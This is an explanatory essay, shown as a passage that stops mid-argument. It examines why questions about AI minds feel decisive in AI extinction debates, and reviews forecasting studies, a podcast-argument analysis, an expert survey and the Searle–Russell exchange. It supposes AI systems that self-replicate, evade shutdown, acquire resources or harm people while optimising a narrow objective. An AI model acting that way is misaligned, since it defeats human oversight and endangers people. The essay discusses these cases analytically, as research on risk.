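# Why pseudo-cruxes feel decisive in debates about AI risk

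## What a pseudo-crux is and how to test for one

In debates about whether artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity, a pseudo-crux is a question that feels decisive even though its answer would not change a person's estimate of the risk, or would change it without good reason. These debates often turn into arguments about machine minds, such as whether a chatbot really thinks, understands, wants anything or is conscious. People argue as if the size of the danger depended on the answer. Some people's estimates do depend on it, but many others would hold the same view of the danger whatever the answer.

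Ruth and Colin are arguing about whether a chatbot thinks. Colin, who has been using it to plan a kitchen extension, says it clearly does, because it noticed that the wall he wanted to remove was holding up the bedroom. Ruth replies that the program strings likely words together and has no idea what a wall is. Colin asks what her own brain does that is so different. Half an hour later, both are annoyed and neither has changed their mind. A friend then asks them to suppose the other is right about the chatbot, and to say whether that would change their estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Ruth's estimate would stay at 10%, because she thinks a machine that only strings words together could still do enormous damage. Colin's would stay at 2%, because he expects people to switch off a dangerous machine whether or not it thinks.

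### p(doom) and crux

Ruth's 10% and Colin's 2% are their p(doom), the probability each gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number means little without a date and a definition. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, asked about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of a population below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The choice of definition can change an estimate a good deal. The sceptical participants in the first study gave a median of roughly 0.1% for existential catastrophe, but 1% for AI killing more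 than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. In this report, Ruth's 10% is her estimate for extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

The word "crux" comes from double crux, a technique for resolving disagreements taught at workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Suppose you think middle school pupils should wear uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. If you would change your mind on learning that uniforms don't have this effect, the claim that they do is a crux for you. It is a double crux if your opponent rejects the claim but would support uniforms on learning that it is true. The two of you can then investigate whether uniforms have this effect instead of arguing about the policy. CFAR also describes the opposite, familiar experience of sitting through ten minutes of careful proof on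 a side point that could never have changed your mind.

CFAR's definition suits beliefs that a person either holds or drops. Risk estimates come in degrees, so a looser definition works better for them. Under this definition, a crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion, which for p(doom) means changing their estimate by an amount that matters.

### Asking for the estimate twice

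You can test whether a question is a crux for someone by asking them to estimate the risk twice, first supposing the answer is yes and then supposing it is no. These are their conditional estimates. They should also say how likely they think a yes is, because an answer that will almost certainly never come should count for little.

Ruth thinks it 30% likely that AI is, or will become, conscious. If it is, her estimate is 10%. If it is not, her estimate is 10%. The question moves nothing. (It may still matter a great deal to her for other reasons, such as how people ought to treat the machine. The test concerns the estimate of risk and nothing else.)

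The next question for her is whether testers will show, by 2030, that AI systems have dangerous autonomous capabilities, such as copying themselves to other computers and evading shutdown. She thinks this is 25% likely. If it happens, her estimate of AI risk would rise 12 points to 22%, and if it doesn't, her estimate would fall 4 points to 6%. Her expected movement is therefore 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 points.

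Her two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer, must also average out to the estimate she holds today. They do, since 0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 6 = 10. So if a yes would raise someone's estimate, a no must lower it. A person who says "10% now, 30% if it turns out to be conscious, and still 10% if it doesn't" has made a mistake, unless a yes is impossible. Rosenberg and colleagues used this rule in their study, asking participants only for the estimate given a yes and calculating the estimate given a no.

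Some people use "crux" for any event that would change their view dramatically, however improbable. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag and keep "crux" for questions with a large expected update. For example, a discovery might raise Ruth's estimate to 90%, but she gives it only a 1 in 200 chance of happening. Her expected movement is then 0.8 of a percentage point, far less than from the undramatic question about capabilities.

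### "Would not move" and "should not move"

Hanna's estimate is also 10%, and she also thinks AI is 30% likely to be conscious. Her estimate would be 31% if AI is conscious and 1% if it is not. Weighted by likelihood, these average to her overall 10%, and her expected movement is 12.6 points. The consciousness question is therefore a crux for Hanna, though not for Ruth, and a bigger one than the capabilities question is for Ruth.

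Consciousness does affect Hanna's estimate, but one can still ask whether 31% and 1% are the right numbers. She may have an argument for them, such as that a conscious machine would care about its own survival and resist shutdown, and some writers do defend links of this sort between consciousness and danger. Or she may just find it hard to fear a machine that isn't conscious. The test gives the same result in both cases because it shows only that her estimate would move, not whether it should. That is why the definition of a pseudo-crux has two halves. Ruth's question about consciousness falls under the first half if it feels decisive to her, while Hanna's falls under the second only if her reasons are bad.

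One way to check Hanna's reasons is to hold other facts fixed. Omar agrees with Ruth that dangerous capabilities are 25% likely, and that the risk is 22% with them and 6% without them. He also suspects that consciousness and dangerous capabilities tend to arrive together. He gives AI a 60% chance of being conscious if the capabilities appear and a 20% chance if they do not, so his overall estimate is 30%. If he learned that AI is conscious, he would raise the chance of dangerous capabilities from 25% to 50%, and his risk estimate would rise to 14%. If he learned that it is not, his risk estimate would fall to about 8%. He is therefore right to change his risk estimate when he learns whether AI is conscious.

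But once Omar knows whether the system has the capabilities, consciousness no longer affects his estimate. It is 22% if the system has them and 6% if it doesn't, whether or not the system is conscious. Philosophers of science call this "screening off." A question about AI minds is screened off from risk when its answer wouldn't change the estimate of someone who already knows what the system can do, what goals it pursues and what safeguards constrain it. For Omar, the answer is useful only as a clue to the system's capabilities, and he would do better to investigate those directly.

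Ordinary conditional estimates mix these effects together. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster who hears "suppose this happens" can consider only the effect of the event itself, or also what the event would reveal about the world. For example, a new law on AI might lower the risk, yet a forecaster who hears about it might raise their estimate, because governments tend to act when something has frightened them. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that most of their participants were forecasting in the second way. Hanna probably is too, so she should be asked whether she would still say 31% and 1% if capabilities, goals and safeguards were all settled. If her two estimates would then be the same, consciousness was a proxy for other things; otherwise, she needs to explain what consciousness adds.

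### Value of information

Expected movement in percentage points is a crude measure because it treats a step from 1% to 4% as equal to one from 40% to 43%. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions in their study by a refinement of this measure, which they call value of information. A question's value is how much the forecaster expects learning its answer to improve their log score on the main question (here, catastrophe by 2100). The log score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.

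Write *p* for the present estimate, *q* for the chance of a yes, and *a* and *b* for the estimates given a yes and a no. Then:

value of information = *q* × D(*a*, *p*) + (1 − *q*) × D(*b*, *p*)

D(*x*, *p*) = *x* log(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when *x* equals *p*, so a question that leaves both conditional estimates unchanged scores zero. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example in the data files for its study. A forecaster with the alias Eve is at 3% and sees a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. If that happened, she would still be at 3%, so the question scores zero for her. Eve's question is about an observable event, so questions about minds are not the only ones that can leave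 estimates unchanged.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good question with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. She would move to 28% if it does, which implies that she would drop to 15.7% if it doesn't. The formula gives her question a value of 0.0045 (with logarithms to base 10). Because that figure means nothing by itself, they divide it by the most that any question could be worth to her, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question is worth about 2% of that maximum. Some questions that ranked highly among the study's more worried participants had similarly low scores.

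The division matters because people with extreme estimates can't expect those estimates to change much. McCaslin and colleagues imagine someone whose estimate is one in a million. To be consistent, he must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will learn something that raises it to 0.1% or more, so even an excellent question would get a tiny raw score from him.

| Person and question | Now | Chance of yes | If yes | If no | Expected movement | Share of maximum value |
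|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, consciousness | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0% |
| Ruth, capabilities | 10% | 25% | 22% | 6% | 6 points | 7% |
| Hanna, consciousness | 10% | 30% | 31% | 1% | 12.6 points | 31% |
| Omar, consciousness | 10% | 30% | 14% | 8.3% | 2.4 points | 1% |
| Alice, self-replication | 20% | 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 5.6 points | 2% |

Alice and Ruth expect the answers to their questions about capabilities to move their estimates by nearly the same number of points, but Ruth's question scores over three times as high on the refined scale. Ruth's estimate would be nearly four times as high after a yes as after a no, while Alice's would be less than twice as high. Hanna's consciousness question has the highest score in the table, but this doesn't show that her reasons are good, because the calculation uses people's conditional estimates as stated, whether or not those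 estimates are sound.

### What a single probability leaves out

All of this assumes that a person's view of the risk fits into one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that it doesn't, because most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance and very little from chance. He imagines a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides alone, you would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But you know of only one star on the six sides, so the chance you can be sure of is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between the two reflects what you don't know about the die.

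Lohn splits an opinion about catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Two people can then share a p(doom) of 25% while knowing very different amounts. Someone who has weighed a full body of evidence might have values of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, while someone who knows next to nothing might have 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

This means the test can give the wrong result. Suppose that Ruth's 10% consists of 0.01 for, 0.09 against and 0.90 ignorance, and that some answer to the question would change these to 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. Her probability stays at 10% because the ratio of for to against stays the same. Yet she has learned a lot, and the Plausibility of catastrophe has dropped from 0.91 to 0.55. Someone who looked only at her conditional estimates would wrongly dismiss the question.

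This gap is real but fixable. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Anyone running the test can put both questions to Ruth under each answer. She would then have to claim that learning whether a chatbot is conscious would strengthen the case for catastrophe and the case against it in equal proportion, which is possible but odd. Lohn acknowledges that his measures also try to put numbers on the unknowable, that analysts have less practice with them, and that the rival rules for combining several experts' answers can give strange and conflicting results. Vagueness also matters less in this test than in most uses of probabilities, because the test compares two answers from the same person, and a vague estimate does little harm if it is vague in the same way both times.

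### When the feeling and the test disagree

Ruth and Colin could have run the test in a minute, but it did not occur to them, and each was sure they were arguing about the heart of the matter. CFAR's double crux method includes a safeguard against this mistake. Once two people think they have found their crux, they spend time imagining each answer to be true, to check whether it would change anyone's mind. Experts also have trouble identifying what would change their minds. When McCaslin and colleagues asked specialists to name events that would shift their estimates and were at least 10% likely, the specialists tended to propose dramatic, improbable ones, though the interviewers suspected that their own technique had encouraged this.

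The feeling may be right and the stated numbers careless. Someone who says "10% either way" after five seconds may not have imagined a conscious machine in any detail, and might give different figures after an hour, so this is worth checking case by case. But suppose Ruth thinks about it for an hour, answers 10% either way, and the next evening argues with Colin about the chatbot as heatedly as before. Then the question must feel decisive to her for some reason other than its effect on her estimate of the risk.

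## What moves estimates of AI risk

Ruth said her estimate would rise if testers found dangerous autonomous capabilities and would not change if the chatbot turned out to be conscious. Ruth is invented, so her answers are not evidence about real people. The best evidence about them comes from a study that paid 22 people to find out what would change one another's minds.

### Two months of paid disagreement

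In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, and others that the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

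To find out, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what would change their minds. The researchers reported it in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

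The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant worked for 31.

When the study began, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

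Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six, a very small group to generalise from, said they had done so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its new language model, just before the study began, and regulators were starting to respond. One of the three halved their estimate from 60% to 30%. Another of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

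Misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock well. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. Both groups knew that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard, that extinction would take many separate failures, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. They also knew that the concerned see fast progress, incentives to be careless, and no solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

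The concerned group's list began with the argument that survival requires many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left this out. The omission matters because the two groups were making the same kind of argument from different defaults. People who treat survival as the default see each extra step needed for extinction as lowering the risk, while those who treat disaster as the default once machines far surpass us see each extra step needed for safety as raising it.

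### Where the two sides part

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main drivers of the disagreement. The groups had different expectations about:

- how long AI will take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains;
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

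These are disagreements about what AI will do and what people will do about it. The item on goals comes closest to a question about minds, but one can ask what an AI system pursues without asking whether it consciously wants anything.

Timing accounts for much of the disagreement between the two groups. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability for a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Someone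 with a p(doom) of 0.1% by 2100 may therefore still see a substantial risk of bad outcomes later.

Differences over timing explain only part of the disagreement, though. The sceptics put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 1%, while the median estimate among the concerned was 32%. The two groups therefore disagree about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

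In making these forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

That last difference may have less to do with temperament than it seems. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to the record. Another accepted this explanation but denied that it helps the concerned side, arguing that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The study covered only one topic, so its results can't show which reading is right.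 It would help to test whether the same people trust long arguments in other disputes.

### The strongest shared crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

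One of the strongest cruxes, which mattered to both groups, was a version of the capabilities question that Ruth answered. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

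If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, because sceptics would give a real demonstration more weight than they had given theory. The concerned group would learn more from a no, because years of progress without these capabilities appearing would reassure them somewhat.

Yet answering the question would do little to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. The median pair stood 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect the answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5%.

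A sceptic who holds the group's median views illustrates the reason. She now puts the risk at 0.1%, thinks a yes is 1% likely, and would raise her estimate to 1% if it came. To be consistent, she must expect to lower her estimate to about 0.09% after a no. So she thinks there is a 99% chance that the answer will barely change her estimate. After a yes, she would be at 1% and the median concerned participant, by their own forecast, would be at 25%, so the same finding would leave them 24 percentage points apart.

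It is possible to imagine a much better question. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two people who put the chance of extinction due to AI at 1% and 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and that it is less than 1% likely otherwise. The first thinks such growth 1% likely and the second 44%, and that accounts for the entire gap:

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 1%

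0.44 × 90% + 0.56 × 0.7% ≈ 40%

By 2030 these two will know whether the growth happened, and they will agree. The real participants disagreed both about how likely the evidence was and about what it would mean. Observing that a machine has copied itself to another computer doesn't by itself settle how much closer to extinction that brings us.

The 5% also has some innocent explanations. Much of what decides the matter may happen in the seven decades between 2030 and 2100. The study may have missed better questions. It also considered the questions one at a time, so it didn't measure how people would respond if several surprising things all happened. Several alarming results together might change the estimate of a sceptic who would dismiss any one of them.

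### Popular questions that move little

Six of the 37 questions, several of them common in public debate, had no value for the median member of either group by the value-of-information measure. The six included whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps on its own, whether AI risk would become more politicised, and whether governments would require tests of AI models before release.

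The result for growth depends heavily on the growth rate and date specified in the question. Another question, on whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, was the most valuable of all for the concerned group, worth about 9% of the maximum. For the sceptics it was worth almost nothing. Someone who calls "the economic impact" the crux may therefore be right only for some growth rates and dates.

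For both groups, the best question with a 2030 deadline was whether other people would change their minds about AI risk. Those people were highly respected alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics.

| Question (deadline 2030) | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find dangerous autonomous capabilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
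| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Major powers go to war | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0% |
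| Technologies able to cause extinction are in prospect | Concerned | 40% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| US growth averages more than 4% a year | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |

Each figure is the group's median for that column. A single person's two conditional estimates would average out to their present estimate, but the group's may not, because the medians in a row can come from different people.

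Peers' views could matter because people defer to their peers, which would be an effect of group membership. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that the crux stands in for evidence nobody can yet name. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably happened to change them. Once you knew what it was, their change of mind would give you no further reason to change yours.

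The table also shows that the groups' uncertainties overlap little. The question about lethal technologies changes the sceptics' estimates, but the median concerned participant stays at 25% whatever the answer, perhaps because people who expect AI far beyond human ability don't think it will lack the means to cause harm. The median person's own best question was worth about 5% of the maximum among the concerned and nearly 10% among the sceptics. But these were often different questions, and an answer that would satisfy one side would not change the other's estimate.

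### No mind question on the list

Judging by their titles, none of the 37 questions was about whether an AI thinks, understands or is conscious. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that events would settle, nearly always by 2030, and there is no agreed test of machine consciousness that could settle one by then. The design would have excluded questions about AI minds even if every participant had thought them decisive, so their absence doesn't show that people on both sides consider them irrelevant.

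Some participants did write about AI as if it had a mind. Several wondered whether an AI would turn out malevolent or benevolent, and one sceptic, under the alias Flint, argued that catastrophe would first require "super-sentient AIs" with a large physical presence in our lives. Flint may have meant only very intelligent machines. The study didn't ask him to estimate the risk from machines that were just as capable but felt nothing, so his meaning remains unclear.

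### What podcast guests contradict each other about

Another way to look for mind questions is to examine the arguments people make when nobody is steering them towards forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines such arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with researchers, entrepreneurs and other public figures, between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and their premises. Two models did each step separately and a third made the final choice. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

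This gave 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of those, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. For each contradictory pair, they looked for the premises that clashed and the root disagreements among them, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

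In one of their pairs, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, holds that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. They disagree on seven points, but four of these follow from a single disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. There are two other underlying disagreements. LeCun expects well-behaved AI systems to counter rogue ones, and he expects countermeasures to emerge as they have for past technologies. Yampolskiy replies to both that extinction allows no second chance. They do not disagree about whether extinction would be bad.

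Across all the existential-risk pairs, the roots fell into these types:

| Type of premise | What it states | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | what is or was the case | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | what is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | what a term covers | 4.0% | 5.5% |

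The last column shows what to expect if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it. Guests disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected, and about present facts half as often. Two thirds of the roots concerned what AI will do or what will cause what. For comparison, Koçak and colleagues found that definitions were about 10% of the roots in arguments over AI and human relationships, where people dispute what counts as a genuine connection. That debate was too small for the excess to be statistically secure.

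The 4% doesn't measure how much questions about minds matter in the debate about extinction. Across all topics, guests left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, and the models had to infer them. A guest who assumes that real intelligence includes good judgement may never say so. Claims about minds can also be other kinds of premise. Under the study's rules, "AI has no will of its own" is a factual premise, and "without evolved drives, a machine has no motive to harm us" is a causal one.

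Premises like these do support conclusions about risk. Eight guests argued that the danger lies in human misuse because AI systems are tools without independent will or agency. Five argued that AI has no motive to threaten us because it lacks the drives evolution gave humans. On the pessimistic side, four argued that a superintelligent machine need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, and that people might therefore fail to recognise the danger. Koçak and colleagues assigned the topic of AI consciousness and moral status only 35 times out of 3,215. Guests seldom drew conclusions about machine consciousness, but this count doesn't measure how often they used a view of machine minds to support a conclusion about something else.

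Premises can also clash without being a crux. Ruth could tell an interviewer that chatbots string words together and Colin could say that they think, and the method would record a contradiction, but not that Ruth's estimate stays at 10% whichever of them is right. Koçak and colleagues claim only to analyse the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that produced their opinions. Guests on one podcast with a strong interest in science and technology are also a narrow sample. People arguing at home or in a newspaper's comments may rely far more on definitions and values.

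### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts on statements about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers. About ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

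The answers fell into two clusters, one around AI as a controllable tool and the other around AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals or drives of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The view of AI as an uncontrollable agent went with the belief that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. These are correlations, and plenty of people will hold some beliefs from each cluster.

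Field also asked how well people knew ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

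Field takes this to suggest that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the link is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Including safety researchers will have strengthened the correlation, because they know the terms from their jobs and almost all of them are worried.

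Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear difference between the groups in how their views shifted. Participants read for only five minutes. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it, including background reading and calls with people who knew the arguments well, and their median estimate of the risk rose by 0.02 of a percentage point. If ignorance of the safety literature were the main cause of scepticism, their estimates should have risen much more.

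The survey also offers rare evidence about mind questions. Field asked whether some AI systems, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare we should care about. He found that 57% of respondents agreed, and he reports that their answers had very little correlation with their other beliefs. If experts judged how dangerous AI is by whether it has an inner life, we would expect their answers to correlate with their views on risk. The evidence is less clear than he suggests, because safety researchers agreed more strongly (averaging 4.3 on a five-point scale) than academics (3.3) or people in industry (3.2). But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, so it is hard to tell whether that difference is meaningful.

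Responses to the statement about goals and drives point the other way. They were associated with views on risk, and people usually ask "does it want anything?" as a question about minds. But a program that keeps working towards a target and gets round attempts to stop it has a goal in the sense that matters to a safety tester, who can observe that behaviour whether or not the program wants anything. Someone who agrees that AI systems will be "tools without their own goals" could mean that they won't behave this way or that they won't want anything, and the survey doesn't distinguish the two. One respondent combined them when naming the top misconception about catastrophic risk, which was that AI will develop its own consciousness and try to eliminate humans, as it does in films.

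### The questions in 2026

Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration run until 2030. The question about dangerous capabilities could be answered yes before the deadline, but it can't be answered no until then. The negative answer that would have lowered the concerned group's estimates is therefore not yet available.

Government institutes and independent groups such as METR now routinely test leading AI systems for autonomous capabilities. Their reports usually describe how far a system got, on which tasks and under what conditions, and readers then have to decide what the result means for the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw that this would be difficult. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already expects dangerous AI will picture a machine defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't will picture a harmless incident that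 meets the criteria on a technicality. Both can then read the same report as confirming what they already thought.

It is hard to say whether estimates have moved as such evidence came in. The collaboration's own figures stop in May 2023. As a rough indication, Koçak and colleagues found that the odds of a podcast guest reaching a pessimistic conclusion about AI were about one and a half times as high after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as before. But that figure pools every topic from jobs to deepfakes, no single topic shows a reliable change, and the later guests were often different people. It also doesn't show that anyone revised their p(doom) because of a test result.

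The evidence that estimates move is therefore stronger for empirical questions about risk than for questions about machine minds. Forecasters have given numbers for how much a finding about capabilities would change their estimates, and a few changed theirs within weeks when governments began to act. None of these studies recorded anyone changing an estimate after learning something about a machine's mind, but none of them tested this, so the comparison is uneven. Good answers to the empirical questions would not end the argument either. If testers showed tomorrow that an AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, Ruth would change her estimate to 22%, and Colin could still reply that people would find a way to switch it off.

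## The case that questions about AI minds do bear on risk

Ruth's estimate would stay at 10% whether or not the chatbot thinks or is conscious. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists would disagree with her, having argued that a machine's inner life affects what it will pursue, what it will be able to do and how it will treat us. If they are right, questions about AI minds feel decisive partly because they are decisive. Their five main arguments concern motives, capabilities, empathy, understanding and moral status. The test for each, called screening off, is whether the answer to a question about the machine's mind would still matter to someone who already knew the system's capabilities, goals and safeguards.

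### Motives

The philosopher John Searle made the argument from motives in 2014, when The New York Review of Books published his review of *Superintelligence*. In that book Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, had warned that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them. Searle thought this was not a real danger, for these reasons:

1. A machine can set out to destroy us only if it has a real motive.
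2. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious, and running a better program will not make them so.
4. Therefore no computer will set out to destroy us.

Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* compares this to the misuse of fire or nuclear reactions. Searle also accepted that a computer can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious. But people who fear a superintelligence imagine something that wants them dead and will keep looking for ways to kill them, and Searle thought that a machine without consciousness could not want anything. On this view, judging the risk starts with finding out whether the machine is conscious.

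Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had it backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety, added in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle had misread Bostrom. On MIRI's reading, Bostrom makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine would have experiences. He worries about a machine that is very good at planning and treats people as resources or competition. MIRI uses Searle's example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. If you were trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue, you would care how good it was at winning, not whether it was "really" playing chess.

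The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explains how a machine could do this without malice. An AI system optimises whatever quantity its designers specify. If that quantity leaves out some things people care about, the system will often push those things to extremes. For example, an AI told to maximise a farm's yield might drain the local river if its objective didn't include preserving the river. Instrumental convergence adds to the danger, because a capable system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources.

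Searle's argument therefore fails at its first step, at least as a reason not to worry. Even if we reserve the words "motive" and "set out" for conscious beings, as he does, a machine without motives in that sense could still choose a series of actions that leads to our deaths. A defender might answer that only a real motive would make a machine persist when circumstances changed. But testers can look for persistence directly, and once they have found it or ruled it out, they would learn nothing more about the danger from knowing whether the machine has real motives.

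### Intelligence and consciousness as separate scales

The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen makes a more general reply in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025, revised May 2026). He quotes an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which someone gives you a program, and you find by analysing its code that running it will destroy humanity. You then learn that the program will also be conscious when it runs. Russell says this should make no difference to your prediction.

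He is right, but only because you have already worked out what the program will do. Nobody can read the code of a modern AI system and predict its effect on humanity with such certainty. Someone without a complete analysis may reasonably look for clues, and the example doesn't show that consciousness would be a bad clue.

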